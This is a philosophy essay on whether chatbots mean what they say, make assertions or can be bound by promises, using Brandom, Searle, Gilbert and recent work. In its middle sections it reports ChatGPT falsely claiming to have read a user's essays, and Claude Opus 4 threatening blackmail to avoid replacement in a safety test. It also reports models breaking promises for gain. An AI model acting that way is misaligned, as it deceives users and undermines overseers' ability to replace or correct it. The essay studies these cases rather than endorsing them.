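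Sambrotta's case for blank columns depends on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and behaving in a way that happens to fit one. Suppose every clerk at the depot writes "Monday" on parcels that leave late on Sunday night. A new clerk who copies them will match the pattern and get the day wrong every time. If being correct just meant doing what is regularly done, none of the clerks would be making a mistake.

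Brandom calls the view that norms are just regularities "regularism". This view leaves no room for a shared mistake and makes it hard to determine which regularity is the norm. If the clerks have never handled a parcel over thirty kilos, their records fit both the rule "write the date of departure" and the rule "write the date of departure, except on parcels over thirty kilos". The opposite view, that following a rule means consulting an explicit instruction, doesn't work either, because applying that instruction would require another, and so on without end. Brandom's solution is that norms exist in practice before anyone states them, because people treat what others do as right or wrong.

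Schlangen makes a similar distinction between norm conformance and norm participation. A program that labels photographs may conform to the norm "given an image like this, say 'There is a tiger'". A participant can also give the norm as a reason and argue about it. If someone objects that the animal is a leopard, they can discuss whether it has stripes or spots. They can also dispute whether a norm has any authority, as in 1893, when the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes even though botanists classify them as fruits.

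Much ordinary talk consists of such corrections. Schlangen cites a study in which about half of the attempts at communication by children between twelve and eighteen months led to repair, meaning an effort to sort out a misunderstanding. Another study, covering several languages, found an attempt at repair about every 1.4 minutes of conversation. Schlangen doubts that a sufficiently accurate system could do without repair, because that would require a single correct set of norms in the data, which is unlikely for a word like "weed".

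Schlangen's paper begins with a GPT-3 model from 2022. When he held up two objects and asked which was green, it repeated its earlier remarks about nature and growth. He concedes that the test was unfair to a model that couldn't see, and the example is now out of date. Chatbots now take images as input, give reasons when users object and change their answers when users correct them. Schlangen wrote that a system able to keep its norms coherent, explain itself by them and respond to corrections would be some way towards meaningful language use. Current systems have come a long way by that standard. But getting better at conversation does not help them meet his other requirement, being able to suffer the consequences.

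### Whether human feedback closes the gap

Brandom explains norms in terms of correction, and people do correct chatbots during post-training. Arai and Tsugawa describe how people's rankings reach the model. Developers first train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two replies people will prefer.

L(θ) = −E[ln σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the reply that people preferred and y_l is the other one. The reward model's score is r_θ, and σ turns the difference between two scores into a number between 0 and 1. L gets smaller as the preferred reply's lead grows. The developers then adjust the chatbot to maximise this:

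E[r_θ(x, y) − β · KL(π_new | π_old)]

Training rewards the chatbot for producing replies y with high scores. The KL term measures how far its output probabilities, π_new, have moved from their values before this stage, π_old, and β sets the size of the penalty for that change. If people preferred "I can't see the depot's records" to an invented date, the chatbot would become less likely to invent one for Ruth.

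Arai and Tsugawa interpret negative feedback as a sanction in Brandom's sense, through which people and the model together establish what counts as correct. They extend this to training in which other models provide the feedback and no people are present. Sambrotta disagrees. He says that correcting a child means treating the child as having undertaken a commitment and as answerable for it. But someone who ranks two replies need not think that anybody has claimed anything. A low ranking could instead be like a taster's low score for a batch of coffee, which holds the roaster to a standard rather than the coffee.

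Treating feedback as the standard of correctness also creates a problem. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that if people consistently marked down a model's ethical answers, it would probably start giving unethical ones. They conclude that truth, for a chatbot, is a matter of agreement with people. But the people who rank replies might regularly prefer a confident date to an honest "I don't know", and calling the confident answers correct would repeat the mistake about the depot clerks. Arai and Tsugawa reply, following H. L. A. Hart, that what looks from outside a community like a set of dispositions is a set of norms for its members. This helps only if the chatbot is a member, which is in dispute.

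Sambrotta also overreaches when he says that even after such training, a model has mastered only statistical norms about which words follow which. He infers what a model has learned from how its developers trained it, which Millière and Buckner warn against. One could equally describe a child's education as a change in the connections between neurons. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, yet it formed an internal record of the board. Human feedback may well teach a model that a parcel which left on Monday can't have been at the depot on Tuesday, and even to withdraw a claim when the evidence goes against it. But such feedback doesn't make the chatbot answerable to Ruth. It usually ends before she uses the chatbot, and since her conversation doesn't normally change the weights, her complaint about a wrong date has no consequences for the model.

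Some philosophers would say that what chatbots lack is feeling. Brandom distinguishes sentience, the conscious awareness that people share with other animals, from sapience, the ability to grasp and use concepts by reasoning with them. Many philosophers assume that sapience requires sentience. Sambrotta cites Simonelli's 2026 paper "Sapience without sentience", which approaches language models from Brandom's theory and proposes that a system could have sapience alone. If that is right, a chatbot's lack of feeling would not by itself show that it means nothing. Sambrotta replies that chatbots lack more than sentience, because they cannot have the statuses of being committed and entitled. This is a separate objection, since someone could accept that grasping concepts takes no feeling and still ask whether anyone can hold a chatbot to what it says. Arai and Tsugawa leave open on what grounds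 a language model would count as sapient.

### Sentences that people score

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) uses Brandom's account to describe a division of labor in which chatbots supply sentences and people do all the scoring. He sets out three conditions: only the receiver enforces correctness, only people are accountable, and an output's practical standing depends entirely on what people do with it. He takes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann the idea that the receiver completes an act of communication, whatever happens inside the sender. Brandom's norms then explain why only some ways of taking a message are correct.

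On this view, "It left on Monday" is a claim that Ruth can add to her score on her own responsibility or reject. This explains how the chatbot can be useful to her even though she enters nothing in Omar's old columns. The view also favours the less demanding version of the challenge about meaning. The sentence can mean what it usually means because people like Ruth interpret and assess it by the usual norms, even though the chatbot owes her no defence of it.

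The claim that only the receiver enforces correctness is doubtful. If the chatbot took Ruth's place and pointed out to Omar that the tracking page contradicts him, he might withdraw his claim. Fenoglio could say that the chatbot's objection counts only because Omar accepts it, but Ruth's objection would also have changed nothing if Omar had ignored it. The difference is that other people can blame Ruth, but not the chatbot, for a careless objection. Fenoglio's account therefore depends mainly on accountability, and enforcing correctness adds little to it.

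Fenoglio thinks the most direct challenge to his view is evidence that models can report on their own internal states. Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity, and the model's reports about itself sometimes, but not reliably, reflected the change. Fenoglio replies that a report can be accurate without being a commitment. To undertake a commitment, a speaker must occupy a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction it and where it bears the consequences of losing its entitlements. He holds that no behaviour could prove that a system occupies such a position. This is a reasonable claim about obligation, which, like being a judge, is a social status that a brain scan would not reveal.

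It fits less well with Fenoglio's claim that the asymmetry does not result from the limits of current technology and holds however capable models become. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the required position. If they could, the asymmetry depends on arrangements that people can change.

### From respect to meaning

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) draws on ethics to argue for doubting that models know what sentences mean.

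1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect", a disposition to give the other person's purpose in the conversation its proper weight and act accordingly.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. They are therefore incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
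5. That requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day models cannot make assertions.
7. Anyone with a competent grasp of what it is for an English sentence to be true knows how to govern their assertions so as to get things right for the listener.
8. Models do not know how to do this, because doing it is a way of exercising discursive respect.
9. So they have no competent grasp of truth in English, and it is hard to see how they could know what English statements mean.

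This kind of respect need not involve admiration. Almotahari borrows it from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who gives the example of a boxer respecting his opponent's left hook. The idea of cooperation comes from Paul Grice, who thought that speakers rely on each other to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Almotahari uses "assertion" as a technical term for giving one's word as part of a joint inquiry, and accepts that people may learn from a chatbot in some other way, perhaps as they do from a reliable clock.

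Almotahari admits that the seventh step is far from obvious, and supports it with an analogy from Michael Dummett. Understanding winning at chess requires knowing that players aim to win, as well as being able to sort final positions into wins and losses. On this view, truth is related to assertion as winning is to chess. But a chess arbiter can know what players aim at without trying to win anything, and a chatbot might likewise know what honest speakers aim at. Almotahari accepts that people can know how to do something they are unable to do, like a violinist with an injured hand. He replies that the violinist only needs the injury to heal, whereas a model would have to gain a vulnerability that obliges other people to respect it.

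The second step, the weakest in the argument, also rests on this vulnerability. Almotahari reasons that in a joint undertaking, respect creates a duty of respect in return, because otherwise one party would be freeloading. Ruth would owe Omar an explanation or an apology if she walked away while he was in the middle of a sentence, but she would owe a chatbot nothing if she closed the browser tab while it was replying. Since she has no duty to return discursive respect to the chatbot, Almotahari concludes that it has none for her. Almotahari suggests that she lacks this duty because nobody can harm the chatbot by rudeness, for example by making it feel small.

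Almotahari himself, however, defines discursive respect as a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's purpose. Whether a chatbot has that disposition depends on how it handles Ruth's question and why, not on what happens to it when she leaves. Two systems could give her purpose the same weight and produce the same careful answers for the same reasons, even if rudeness could hurt only one of them. On Almotahari's reasoning, only that one would be cooperating with her, although its vulnerability makes no difference to how it helps her find the parcel.

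The browser tab example also has a simpler explanation. Almotahari grants, for the sake of argument, that a chatbot has conversational goals in some thin sense. The depot chatbot's goal is presumably to help Ruth, so if she leaves because the parcel has just arrived, she hasn't frustrated that goal and has nothing to apologise for. Almotahari also allows that an adult may have discursive respect for a small child without the child owing any in return. He attributes this to the adult's role as a caretaker and says that such talk isn't fully cooperative in Grice's sense. But the example still shows that having this disposition doesn't always create a duty in the other person, so the absence of a duty is poor evidence that the disposition is missing.

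Almotahari argues more directly for the second step by saying that developers train models to produce plausible text without regard to whether it is true. That describes pretraining but leaves out the rewards for accuracy in post-training. It also would not show that current models cannot care about the answer in the thin sense he has granted.

He also uses the conclusion about cooperation against Mandelkern and Linzen's view that models borrow reference from a community of speakers. He argues that members of a linguistic community can speak cooperatively with one another, so a model that can't do this belongs to no such community and can't borrow reference from one. Without the second step, this objection is unsupported too. The judgement about the browser tab is still convincing as a judgement about what people owe chatbots, and it counts against treating the chatbot as a party to the conversation.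 But it gives no reason to think that "Monday" in the chatbot's reply means anything other than Monday.

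## Whether a model's statements are assertions

Even if "It left on Monday" means the same on the depot chatbot's screen as it would if Omar said it, Ruth can still ask whether anybody has told her so. Philosophers have studied assertion more closely than any other speech act, and it demands less of a speaker than promising does, so it is a good first test of whether a chatbot takes part in the social world. Williams and Bayne add that if chatbots can't assert anything, it is hardly plausible that they hold conversations.

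### The case for chatbot assertion

Being informative seems to be part of what chatbots are for. People ask them about parcels and tax forms because the answers are right often enough, which helps explain why companies keep offering chatbots.

Chatbots also do different things with similar sentences. If someone asks for a ghost story, a chatbot may write that a lorry left the depot at midnight with nobody at the wheel, and no reader will complain that the lorry didn't exist. If the chatbot wrote the same sentence in reply to Ruth, she would call it a hallucination, the usual word for a falsehood that a model presents as fact. As Williams and Bayne point out, this complaint presupposes that some outputs present things as facts and others don't.

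An asserter should defend their claims and withdraw mistaken ones, and chatbots now do both fairly well. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents argue under explicit rules. When one agent makes a claim, the other may ask why, claim the opposite, concede or ask a question. Making a claim adds it to the speaker's list of commitments, and retracting it removes it. An agent that withdraws its opening claim ends the dialogue, but the rules impose no further penalty for having been wrong.

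A real conversation illustrates how little may lie behind such behaviour. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) examines in detail an exchange with ChatGPT that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to essays and asked for help choosing which to show a literary agent. It praised essays it had not opened. When she asked whether it was actually reading them, it replied that it was, "every word", and quoted lines she hadn't written. When she objected, it took this back and said that it could usually read articles on one website but not on another, although it had not read the essays on the first site either.

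ChatGPT's replies suited Guinzburg's challenges very well but had no connection with what the system had done. Defending and retracting claims are therefore, on their own, weak evidence of a speaker who stands behind them. The exchange doesn't show that nobody asserted anything, since a person who bluffed like this would certainly be making false assertions.

### Butlin and Viebahn's two requirements

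In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for being able to assert. The first is that the system's outputs have a descriptive function, meaning that their function is to be true or informative. A model that has only been pretrained fails this requirement because its outputs only have the function of being statistically likely. A model that developers have trained further for correctness, or for keeping to what its sources support, may meet it.

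*The Polite Liar* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that a model's outputs have a descriptive function. It argues that training on people's preferences rewards courtesy to users whether or not what the model says is true. One of its examples is a model that states "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. But a thing can have a function and perform it badly, or have other functions that interfere with it. A newspaper that prints flattering profiles of its advertisers still has the function of informing its readers. Similarly, developers who mark down false answers give a model's outputs a descriptive function, even if the rest of the training rewards something else. *The Polite Liar* also treats the model as making assertions, and objects that they are unjustified.

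The second requirement is that the agents a system deals with can sanction it. Assertion is a practice with norms, and on this view the norms apply only to speakers who face some penalty for breaking them. The penalty is usually mild, since people simply stop believing the offender. The online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes a similar demand on behalf of readers, who want anyone making a public claim to "stake some reputation" on it. According to Williams and Bayne, sanctionability has three conditions:

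1. Other people keep track of the speaker's credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Chatbots meet the first condition, since Ruth can learn that the depot's chatbot is unreliable about weekend deliveries. Butlin and Viebahn think some chatbots may meet the second, because people's judgements of their credibility shape them in post-training. This is a little generous, since the people who rate replies are rarely the people who later use the chatbot. Still, a chatbot often becomes more careful within a conversation after a user catches it in an error.

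Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots fail the third condition, and they defend the condition with an example. They describe a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After a certain number of presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, because people keep track of its accuracy and it responds to them. Yet it seems wrong to say that the thermometer asserts that it is twenty degrees outside, or that pressing the button punishes it. Their explanation is that nothing is at stake for the thermometer. They suggest that having interests, though difficult to define, would probably require being conscious or caring about something, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

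But besides lacking interests, the thermometer can't explain a reading, withdraw one or make up a story about the weather. Williams and Bayne suspect that if it had these abilities and internal states resembling beliefs, people would be less sure that it was incapable of even a partial form of assertion. To show that interests make the difference, one would have to compare two systems that differed only in whether they had interests.

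A dying man who lies about where he buried the money makes a false assertion, even though his reputation can no longer do him any good. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that they require only the capacity to be sanctioned, which he has had all his life. That is fair, but it means that the third condition concerns what sort of being the speaker is, rather than what he stood to lose when he spoke. A speaker quite plausibly has to meet that condition for others to be able to hold him to account, but it is less obvious that he has to meet it merely to state that a parcel left on Monday.

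### Understanding and intention

Other objections concern what goes on inside the speaker. One is that a chatbot can't assert what it doesn't understand. Williams and Bayne reply that understanding comes in degrees. A person blind from birth can partly understand the word "red" from its connections with other words, and words like "infinity" or "permissible" depend much less on the senses.

Intentions and beliefs are more contentious. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote that the concept of assertion is "tied to the notion of deciding to say something" that may or may not match one's belief. Liars assert things they don't believe, so assertion must require a capacity for belief rather than belief itself. Evidence that models have something like beliefs and intentions comes from experiments on their internal activity. In two models from Meta's LLaMA family, Marks and Tegmark (2024) found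 patterns that tracked whether a statement was true. By altering these patterns, they made the models treat false statements as true and true statements as false. Todd and colleagues found states that represent a task, such as translating into Spanish, and could start or interrupt the task by altering them. Williams and Bayne think such states have some features of beliefs and intentions.

Stone and Stojnić are more sceptical about intentions, although they think that chatbots' sentences are meaningful without them. Their main argument is that post-training scores particular texts, whereas an intention to communicate is an intention to get a particular proposition across. Suppose a user asks whether a parcel left on Monday or Tuesday and adds that she thinks it was Monday. A chatbot that has merely learned that people like the word "yes" might answer "Yes, it's Monday" if she is right and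 "Yes, it's Tuesday" if she is wrong. They also point out that someone who forms an intention settles on a course of action and stops considering alternatives, while a system that picks the highest-scoring output need not settle on anything. In their view, giving the model documents or having it write out its reasoning first doesn't change this. But a reward for text might well produce a system that forms plans, if planning is a good way to get the reward. Experiments like Todd's can test whether this has happened.

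Almotahari quotes Freiman and Miller, who ask why an airport announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. The message has the same function, and passengers learn from it in the same way. An enthusiast could concede the whole objection, call the computer's announcement a "quasi-assertion", and say that beliefs and intentions don't affect how passengers get the knowledge. That may be true, but somebody has to answer for the announcement when it gives the wrong gate, and nobody thinks the computer is responsible.

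Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* puts the boundary in about the right place. He doubts that using language requires elaborate intentions, since a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" doesn't have them, and an official's "I now pronounce you" works because of the official's role. He then distinguishes responsiveness to norms, which means adjusting to corrections in ways that keep a conversation on track, from ownership of norms, which means treating one's claims as commitments one can be held accountable for. He thinks language models have only responsiveness.

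### Tiehen's causal argument

Many philosophers follow Paul Grice in holding that a speaker must have thoughts about the hearer's thoughts. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), Tiehen uses a version of this view on which someone asserts that it is raining by uttering a sentence with that meaning and intending the hearer to believe it, partly as a result of recognising this intention. Tiehen leaves open whether language models have intentions, but argues that they can't have intentions about anybody's beliefs.

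1. Nothing can learn what causes what from statistical associations alone. Standard language models learn only from such associations, so they do not understand causation.
2. People make sense of each other by using a theory of mind, a mostly unspoken theory of what mental states cause, for instance that fear causes flight.
3. Something that does not understand causation can't have such a theory, and therefore has no concept of belief or intention.
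4. Speech acts require intentions about other people's mental states, so language models can't perform them.

The first step comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia in Spain for the years 1600 to 1836. Rain was 71 per cent more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it during the previous month. The economists who studied the records don't think that the prayers worked. In Murcia a long dry spell tends to end in rain, and it also leads people to pray. If they are right, then in Pearl's notation:

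P(rain | prayer) > P(rain)

P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain)

The first line describes what to expect after seeing people pray, while the second describes what to expect if someone makes them pray whatever the weather. The records support the first line, but they are equally compatible with prayer causing rain, so ruling that out requires a causal assumption from outside the records.

Pearl is right about records of this kind, but a language model learns from text that includes the economists' explanation, reports of experiments in which researchers intervened, and many remarks about what caused what. Tiehen could answer that the model learns only which words tend to occur near "cause", as he thinks it does with "belief". That might be true, but it is a claim about what models do with the information, and Pearl's argument doesn't establish it. Unlike the church records, post-training also carries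 information about the effects of the model's own outputs, because the reward depends on the model's reply. The model gets similar information when it runs a program, reads the error message and tries again.

Two of the other steps rest on assumptions that Tiehen acknowledges. Some psychologists hold that people understand others by simulating them, without using a causal theory. Some philosophers hold that an assertion only has to express the speaker's belief and need not aim to produce one in the hearer.

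Language models also do well on tests of mind-reading. In a 2024 study that Tiehen cites, GPT-4 answered 93 per cent of questions about sixth-order mental states correctly (what I know that you believe that I want, and so on), compared with 82 per cent for people. He suggests that it did this by learning how words like "believe" and "want" go together, since these words appear in text even though the beliefs themselves are hidden. He argues that if models understood minds, they would constantly use that understanding to plead, threaten and lie in pursuit of their goals, and he found little evidence that they do. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened to blackmail the philosopher Seth Lazar in 2023, it didn't follow up the threat and had no clear goal in making it.

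Recent results count against him by this test. In May 2025 Anthropic published a safety test in which its Claude Opus 4 model played an assistant at a fictional company. The model received emails indicating that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. It often threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. Ololade and Galvis cite a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues in which models in strategic settings broke public promises for gain. Claude's threat, unlike Bing's, was aimed at something a particular person would fear and served an obvious goal, even though these were tests and one could say that a model in an invented office is continuing a familiar kind of story.

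Zheng and colleagues' experiments on Moore's paradox suggest the opposite. What the models accepted as listeners didn't match what they predicted as speakers, roughly as one would expect if they had learned more about sentences than about minds. Tiehen's suspicion about how models pass the tests may therefore still be partly right. But his stronger conclusion, that no standard language model could represent a belief, depends on an outdated description of their training.

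### Speaking for a principal

On one account, when a system speaks on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, the principal makes the assertion. For example, when a loudspeaker sends passengers to the wrong gate, they complain to the airline. Nickel proposed in 2013 that artificial speech in general works this way. He compared it to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. The girl does the talking, but the father is responsible for the request. Green and Michel (2022) discuss a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. The department implicitly endorses whatever the system issues, so the department, rather than the system, fines the driver.

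The best objection is that many chatbots have no obvious principal. Nobody at OpenAI told Guinzburg that her essay was "stunning", and nobody there had agreed to stand by whatever ChatGPT might say about it. Stone and Stojnić explain that the text of older systems, such as departure boards, can take its meaning from the engineers' design, because the engineers make sure that it reports the data they feed into it. But no designer determined that ChatGPT's phrase "those pieces" would refer to Guinzburg's essays.

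Butlin and Viebahn raise a further difficulty, which applies even when there is a principal. Someone who reads out another person's script is only a conduit, but a representative who chooses her own words makes her own claims about what her principal thinks, and people can blame her if she gets it wrong. Williams and Bayne think that chatbots do too much to be conduits, while treating them as representatives brings back all the objections about understanding, intention and sanctions.

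This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what the chatbot itself is doing, but less serious for Ruth, who wants to know whom to hold to the claim. The depot put the chatbot at the counter to answer questions like hers, so however skilled the chatbot is at choosing words, the depot can hardly say afterwards that nobody is responsible for its answers. The law of agency has its own tests for when one party's words bind another.

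Being responsible for an output is different from asserting it. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) observes that most critics who have considered the matter think a human being must always be responsible for what machines do. One could agree and still deny that this person has said anything. If a parrot insults guests, its owner may owe them an apology, but she hasn't insulted them.

### Make-believe

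Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe. On his account, the outputs are literally meaningless but "fictionally meaningful", because users treat the chatbot as a character who says things, as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. In this kind of game, people care more about the prop than about the story. Someone who says that a town lies on the heel of Italy's boot uses an imaginary boot to convey a fact about Italy. Similarly, Ruth can find out about her parcel by pretending that the chatbot is telling her about it. Mallory compares this with how people learn from scientific instruments.

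Part of this view is easy to give up. If Stone and Stojnić are right that sentences can have their ordinary meaning without a speaker's intentions, then only the speaker has to be fictional. Williams and Bayne object to what remains. Mallory sees no deep difference in this respect between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop. But regardless of what anyone pretends, a chatbot that can explain an answer and has internal states that track whether statements are true is closer to being a speaker than a calculator is.

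It is also doubtful that all users are pretending. Friend and Goffin, in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, report the worry that people respond to emotionally expressive chatbots as if they were real persons, which can leave them open to dependency and exploitation. A user who believes that the chatbot cares about her isn't pretending. And if Ruth drives to the depot because of a make-believe assertion, she has still wasted a journey. A fictionalist would have to refer her to the depot's management, and so would need some of the proxy view as well.

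### Partial assertion

Williams and Bayne base their idea of "proto-assertion" on how small children talk. A toddler who is asked what she did today might say "zoo!" She may have a confused idea of what a zoo is, little grasp of what her listener knows and no reputation to protect. Yet she is doing something close to what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne think that the ability to assert develops piece by piece, and that chatbots, like toddlers, have some of the pieces, though not necessarily the same ones. A chatbot defends its claims far better than a toddler, but its interactions with the world and other people are much more limited.

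Green and Michel reject the idea of a partial speech act, holding that promising, asserting and betting are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". Williams and Bayne are more convincing about abilities, since the understanding and mind-reading that go into assertion clearly develop by degrees. But having an ability differs from having a certain standing. A learner may be very nearly able to drive, but she still either has a licence or doesn't. Learner's permits exist, but they usually require a licensed driver in the next seat. "Proto-assertion" describes well what the chatbot does when it says the parcel left on Monday, but it leaves open whether Ruth can demand a defence of the claim, and from whom.

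### A wider concept of assertion

The remaining option is to change the concept of assertion. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) sort theories of assertion into four kinds, which define it by the norms that govern it, its effects, its causes or the commitments that go with it. They predict that all of these will prove "parochial", too closely modelled on human beings, and that philosophers who abstract from the human details will find a notion of assertion that fits machines. They don't carry out this project, partly because Cappelen doubts that assertion is a useful category. Williams and Bayne object that someone would have to produce this wider theory and show that it is better than the existing ones.

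The difficulty appears when the wider concept is applied to a theory of the fourth kind, such as John MacFarlane's. He holds that someone who asserts a claim commits herself to withdrawing it if others show that it is untrue. A chatbot may be very likely to withdraw a claim that others show is untrue. If the wider concept requires only that likelihood, it fits chatbots but leaves out the commitment. If it keeps the commitment, one still has to explain how a chatbot could have one.

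In their later book *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the bolder view that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, such as that it understands and answers questions, and criticise the inference that a model is *just* completing text because it completes text. By the same reasoning, they say, a hundred-dollar bill would be just dyed linen and cotton. The criticism is fair, but the example suits speech acts better than minds, since a banknote is more than cloth because of how people treat it.

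In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens notes that people receive promises, orders and job offers by email and can no longer be confident that a person wrote them. If these acts require a speaker's intention, people can't safely treat any such email as a real promise, order or offer. Cousens proposes that an utterance gets its force from its contribution to the conversational score, not from the speaker's intention or the audience's recognition of it. An emailed promise could then count as a promise even if no person wrote it. The proposal works well when the email comes from an employer's account, because there is an obvious party whose score should change. When a general-purpose chatbot produces the words "I promise", the proposal explains how a promise could exist without an intention, but it doesn't identify who is committed.

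### Why a promise is harder

An assertion can still be defended after its speaker has left. If Omar tells Ruth that the parcel left on Monday and then resigns, his claim is already true or false, and a colleague can defend it just as well by producing the driver's log. The speaker's duty to answer challenges may never come up. It is therefore at least tempting to count a chatbot's statement as an assertion, because Ruth can use the records to get much of what she wants from an assertion, whoever or whatever produced the sentence.

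"I'll remind you tomorrow at nine" is different because it concerns something the speaker has yet to do. If a neighbour happens to mention the phone call at nine, the woman gets her reminder, but the promiser hasn't kept the promise. The promise requires a party that exists now, will still exist at nine as the same party, and can act or arrange for someone to act on its behalf. Ololade and Galvis distinguish models that break promises they could have kept from models that make empty commitments, which were impossible to keep from the start. A chatbot that has wrongly stated that a reminder is set can correct the statement, but one that has promised a reminder it has no way to send can't keep the promise by saying something more.

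## How social recognition creates obligations

A six-year-old who says "I promise to pay you a thousand pounds" uses the right words and understands most of them, but nobody would think she owed the money. If her aunt said the same thing to a builder, the aunt would owe it. The child and her aunt differ in what they can do and in how other people treat them, and philosophers disagree about which difference matters more. If treatment alone were enough, people could obligate a chatbot to remind somebody of something just by agreeing that it was obligated.

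### From a banknote to a duty

In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle explains how a fact can exist because people recognise it. A twenty-euro note can buy lunch only because people accept it as money, whereas a pocket knife cuts because of its physical structure. His argument from the banknote to obligations has five steps.

1. **X counts as Y in context C.** A thing or person, X, has the status Y in certain circumstances. Printed paper of the right kind counts as money in the euro area.
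2. **Collective recognition.** The people concerned accept that X has this status. They need not do so formally. Searle imagines a group that won't decide anything until Sally arrives, and so makes her the boss without ever appointing her.
3. **Status function.** X can now do something that it could not do by its physical nature alone. The US president can veto a law, however weak he is.
4. **Deontic power.** The status brings rights, duties, permissions or authority. The president has a right to veto and a duty to give the State of the Union message every year.
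5. **A reason that doesn't depend on what one wants.** On the day of a talk he has promised to give, Searle may feel like staying in bed or going to a museum. If he recognises the obligation, he has a reason to give the talk anyway.

The formula also applies to its own results. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as making a promise, and some promises count as contracts. Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Searle's derivation of promissory obligation*, sets out how Searle gets from words to a duty:

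Tom says "I hereby promise to give Mary five dollars" → Tom has promised → Tom has undertaken an obligation → Tom has an obligation → Tom ought, as regards that obligation, to pay her

Searle treats everything after the first arrow as true by definition, so anyone who accepts this but denies that a chatbot owes anything must deny that its words count as a promise. Tsohatzidis rejects the later steps, arguing that some promises create no obligation. He also objects, more usefully here, that Searle's starting point isn't neutral. Searle wanted to derive a duty from what he took to be a neutral fact, that Tom promised, but on his own later theory a promise is already a status with rights and duties attached. So nobody can first establish, as a plain fact about software, that a chatbot has promised something and then ask whether it owes anything, because counting its words as a promise already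 settles that question.

A banknote, a judge and a corporation all have a recognised status, but they differ at the fifth step. The duties that go with a banknote fall on people, such as a creditor who has to accept it. A judge can notice that she must withdraw from a friend's case and do so, even if she wants to hear it. Searle says a corporation's founders create it "out of nothing", since no existing object becomes the corporation. It can owe a supplier money after everyone who signed the contract has left, but it recognises and pays the debt through people. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) contrasts Velasquez, who thinks groups have intentions only in an "as-if" sense, with List, who thinks nobody can make sense of their behaviour without treating them as agents with goals.

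The depot's chatbot has its role at the counter because the company put it there and customers accept it, and a banknote has its value for the same kind of reason. Unlike a banknote, the chatbot can interpret a stated duty and act on it. If its instructions forbid it to give out customers' addresses, it will usually refuse, even when someone asks politely. Searle would probably still class it with the banknote, because he assumes conscious human beings from the start and suspects that only people recognise duties as reasons to act. But one can also ask whether an earlier promise still guides the system when a later request conflicts with it.

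*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* tested whether AI assistants keep a promise when someone with no authority to cancel it tells them to drop it. In one example, an assistant in a simulated workplace channel promised Alice that it would book a room once an agenda was final, and a colleague then told it not to. Without instructions about who could cancel, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83 per cent of runs and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B in 89 per cent, mostly without asking anyone. When nobody tried to cancel, they dropped it in 17 and 31 per cent of runs, respectively. After the operator added a paragraph saying that only the person who had made a request, or someone she named, could cancel it, both models generally checked with her first. Unlike a banknote, then, these systems can be guided by a written rule, but having made a promise seems to give them little reason to refuse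 when someone else tells them to drop it.

### Binding each other

Searle's account relies on recognition by a community, but the philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks two people can bind each other without it. In an example from *Joint Commitment* (Gilbert, 2015), Bob asks Lily "Shall we dance?" and she agrees. Each has openly expressed readiness to be committed together with the other, and both know this, which Gilbert considers sufficient. Neither can now call off the dance alone, and each has the standing to demand that the other carry on and to rebuke them for stopping.

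Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, explains where this standing comes from. If Marta and José are walking to the bank together and José stops, Marta has the standing to tell him to keep going. A passer-by doesn't, because it was Marta who helped determine what the two of them ought to do. The obligation need not be moral. Two burglars working together have the same standing towards each other, although neither should use it.

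Suppose the woman asks for her reminder and the chatbot replies, "I'll remind you tomorrow at nine." On the least demanding view of what the chatbot's readiness requires, the reply only has to make its behaviour easier to predict. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes a functional approach of this kind, in which commitments make working together smoother by reducing uncertainty about what a partner will do. A robot could meet this standard by signalling that it will hold up its end of a table until the other end is down.

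Gilbert denies that expectations are enough to create a commitment. She describes regularly giving food to a homeless person near her house without ever having promised or decided to continue. The person has come to rely on her, and she may have a moral duty to go on, but she has not committed herself by an act of will. Users can come to rely on a chatbot's reminders in the same way. The company may well have a duty to warn them before it switches the service off, but their reliance doesn't make the chatbot a party to any commitment.

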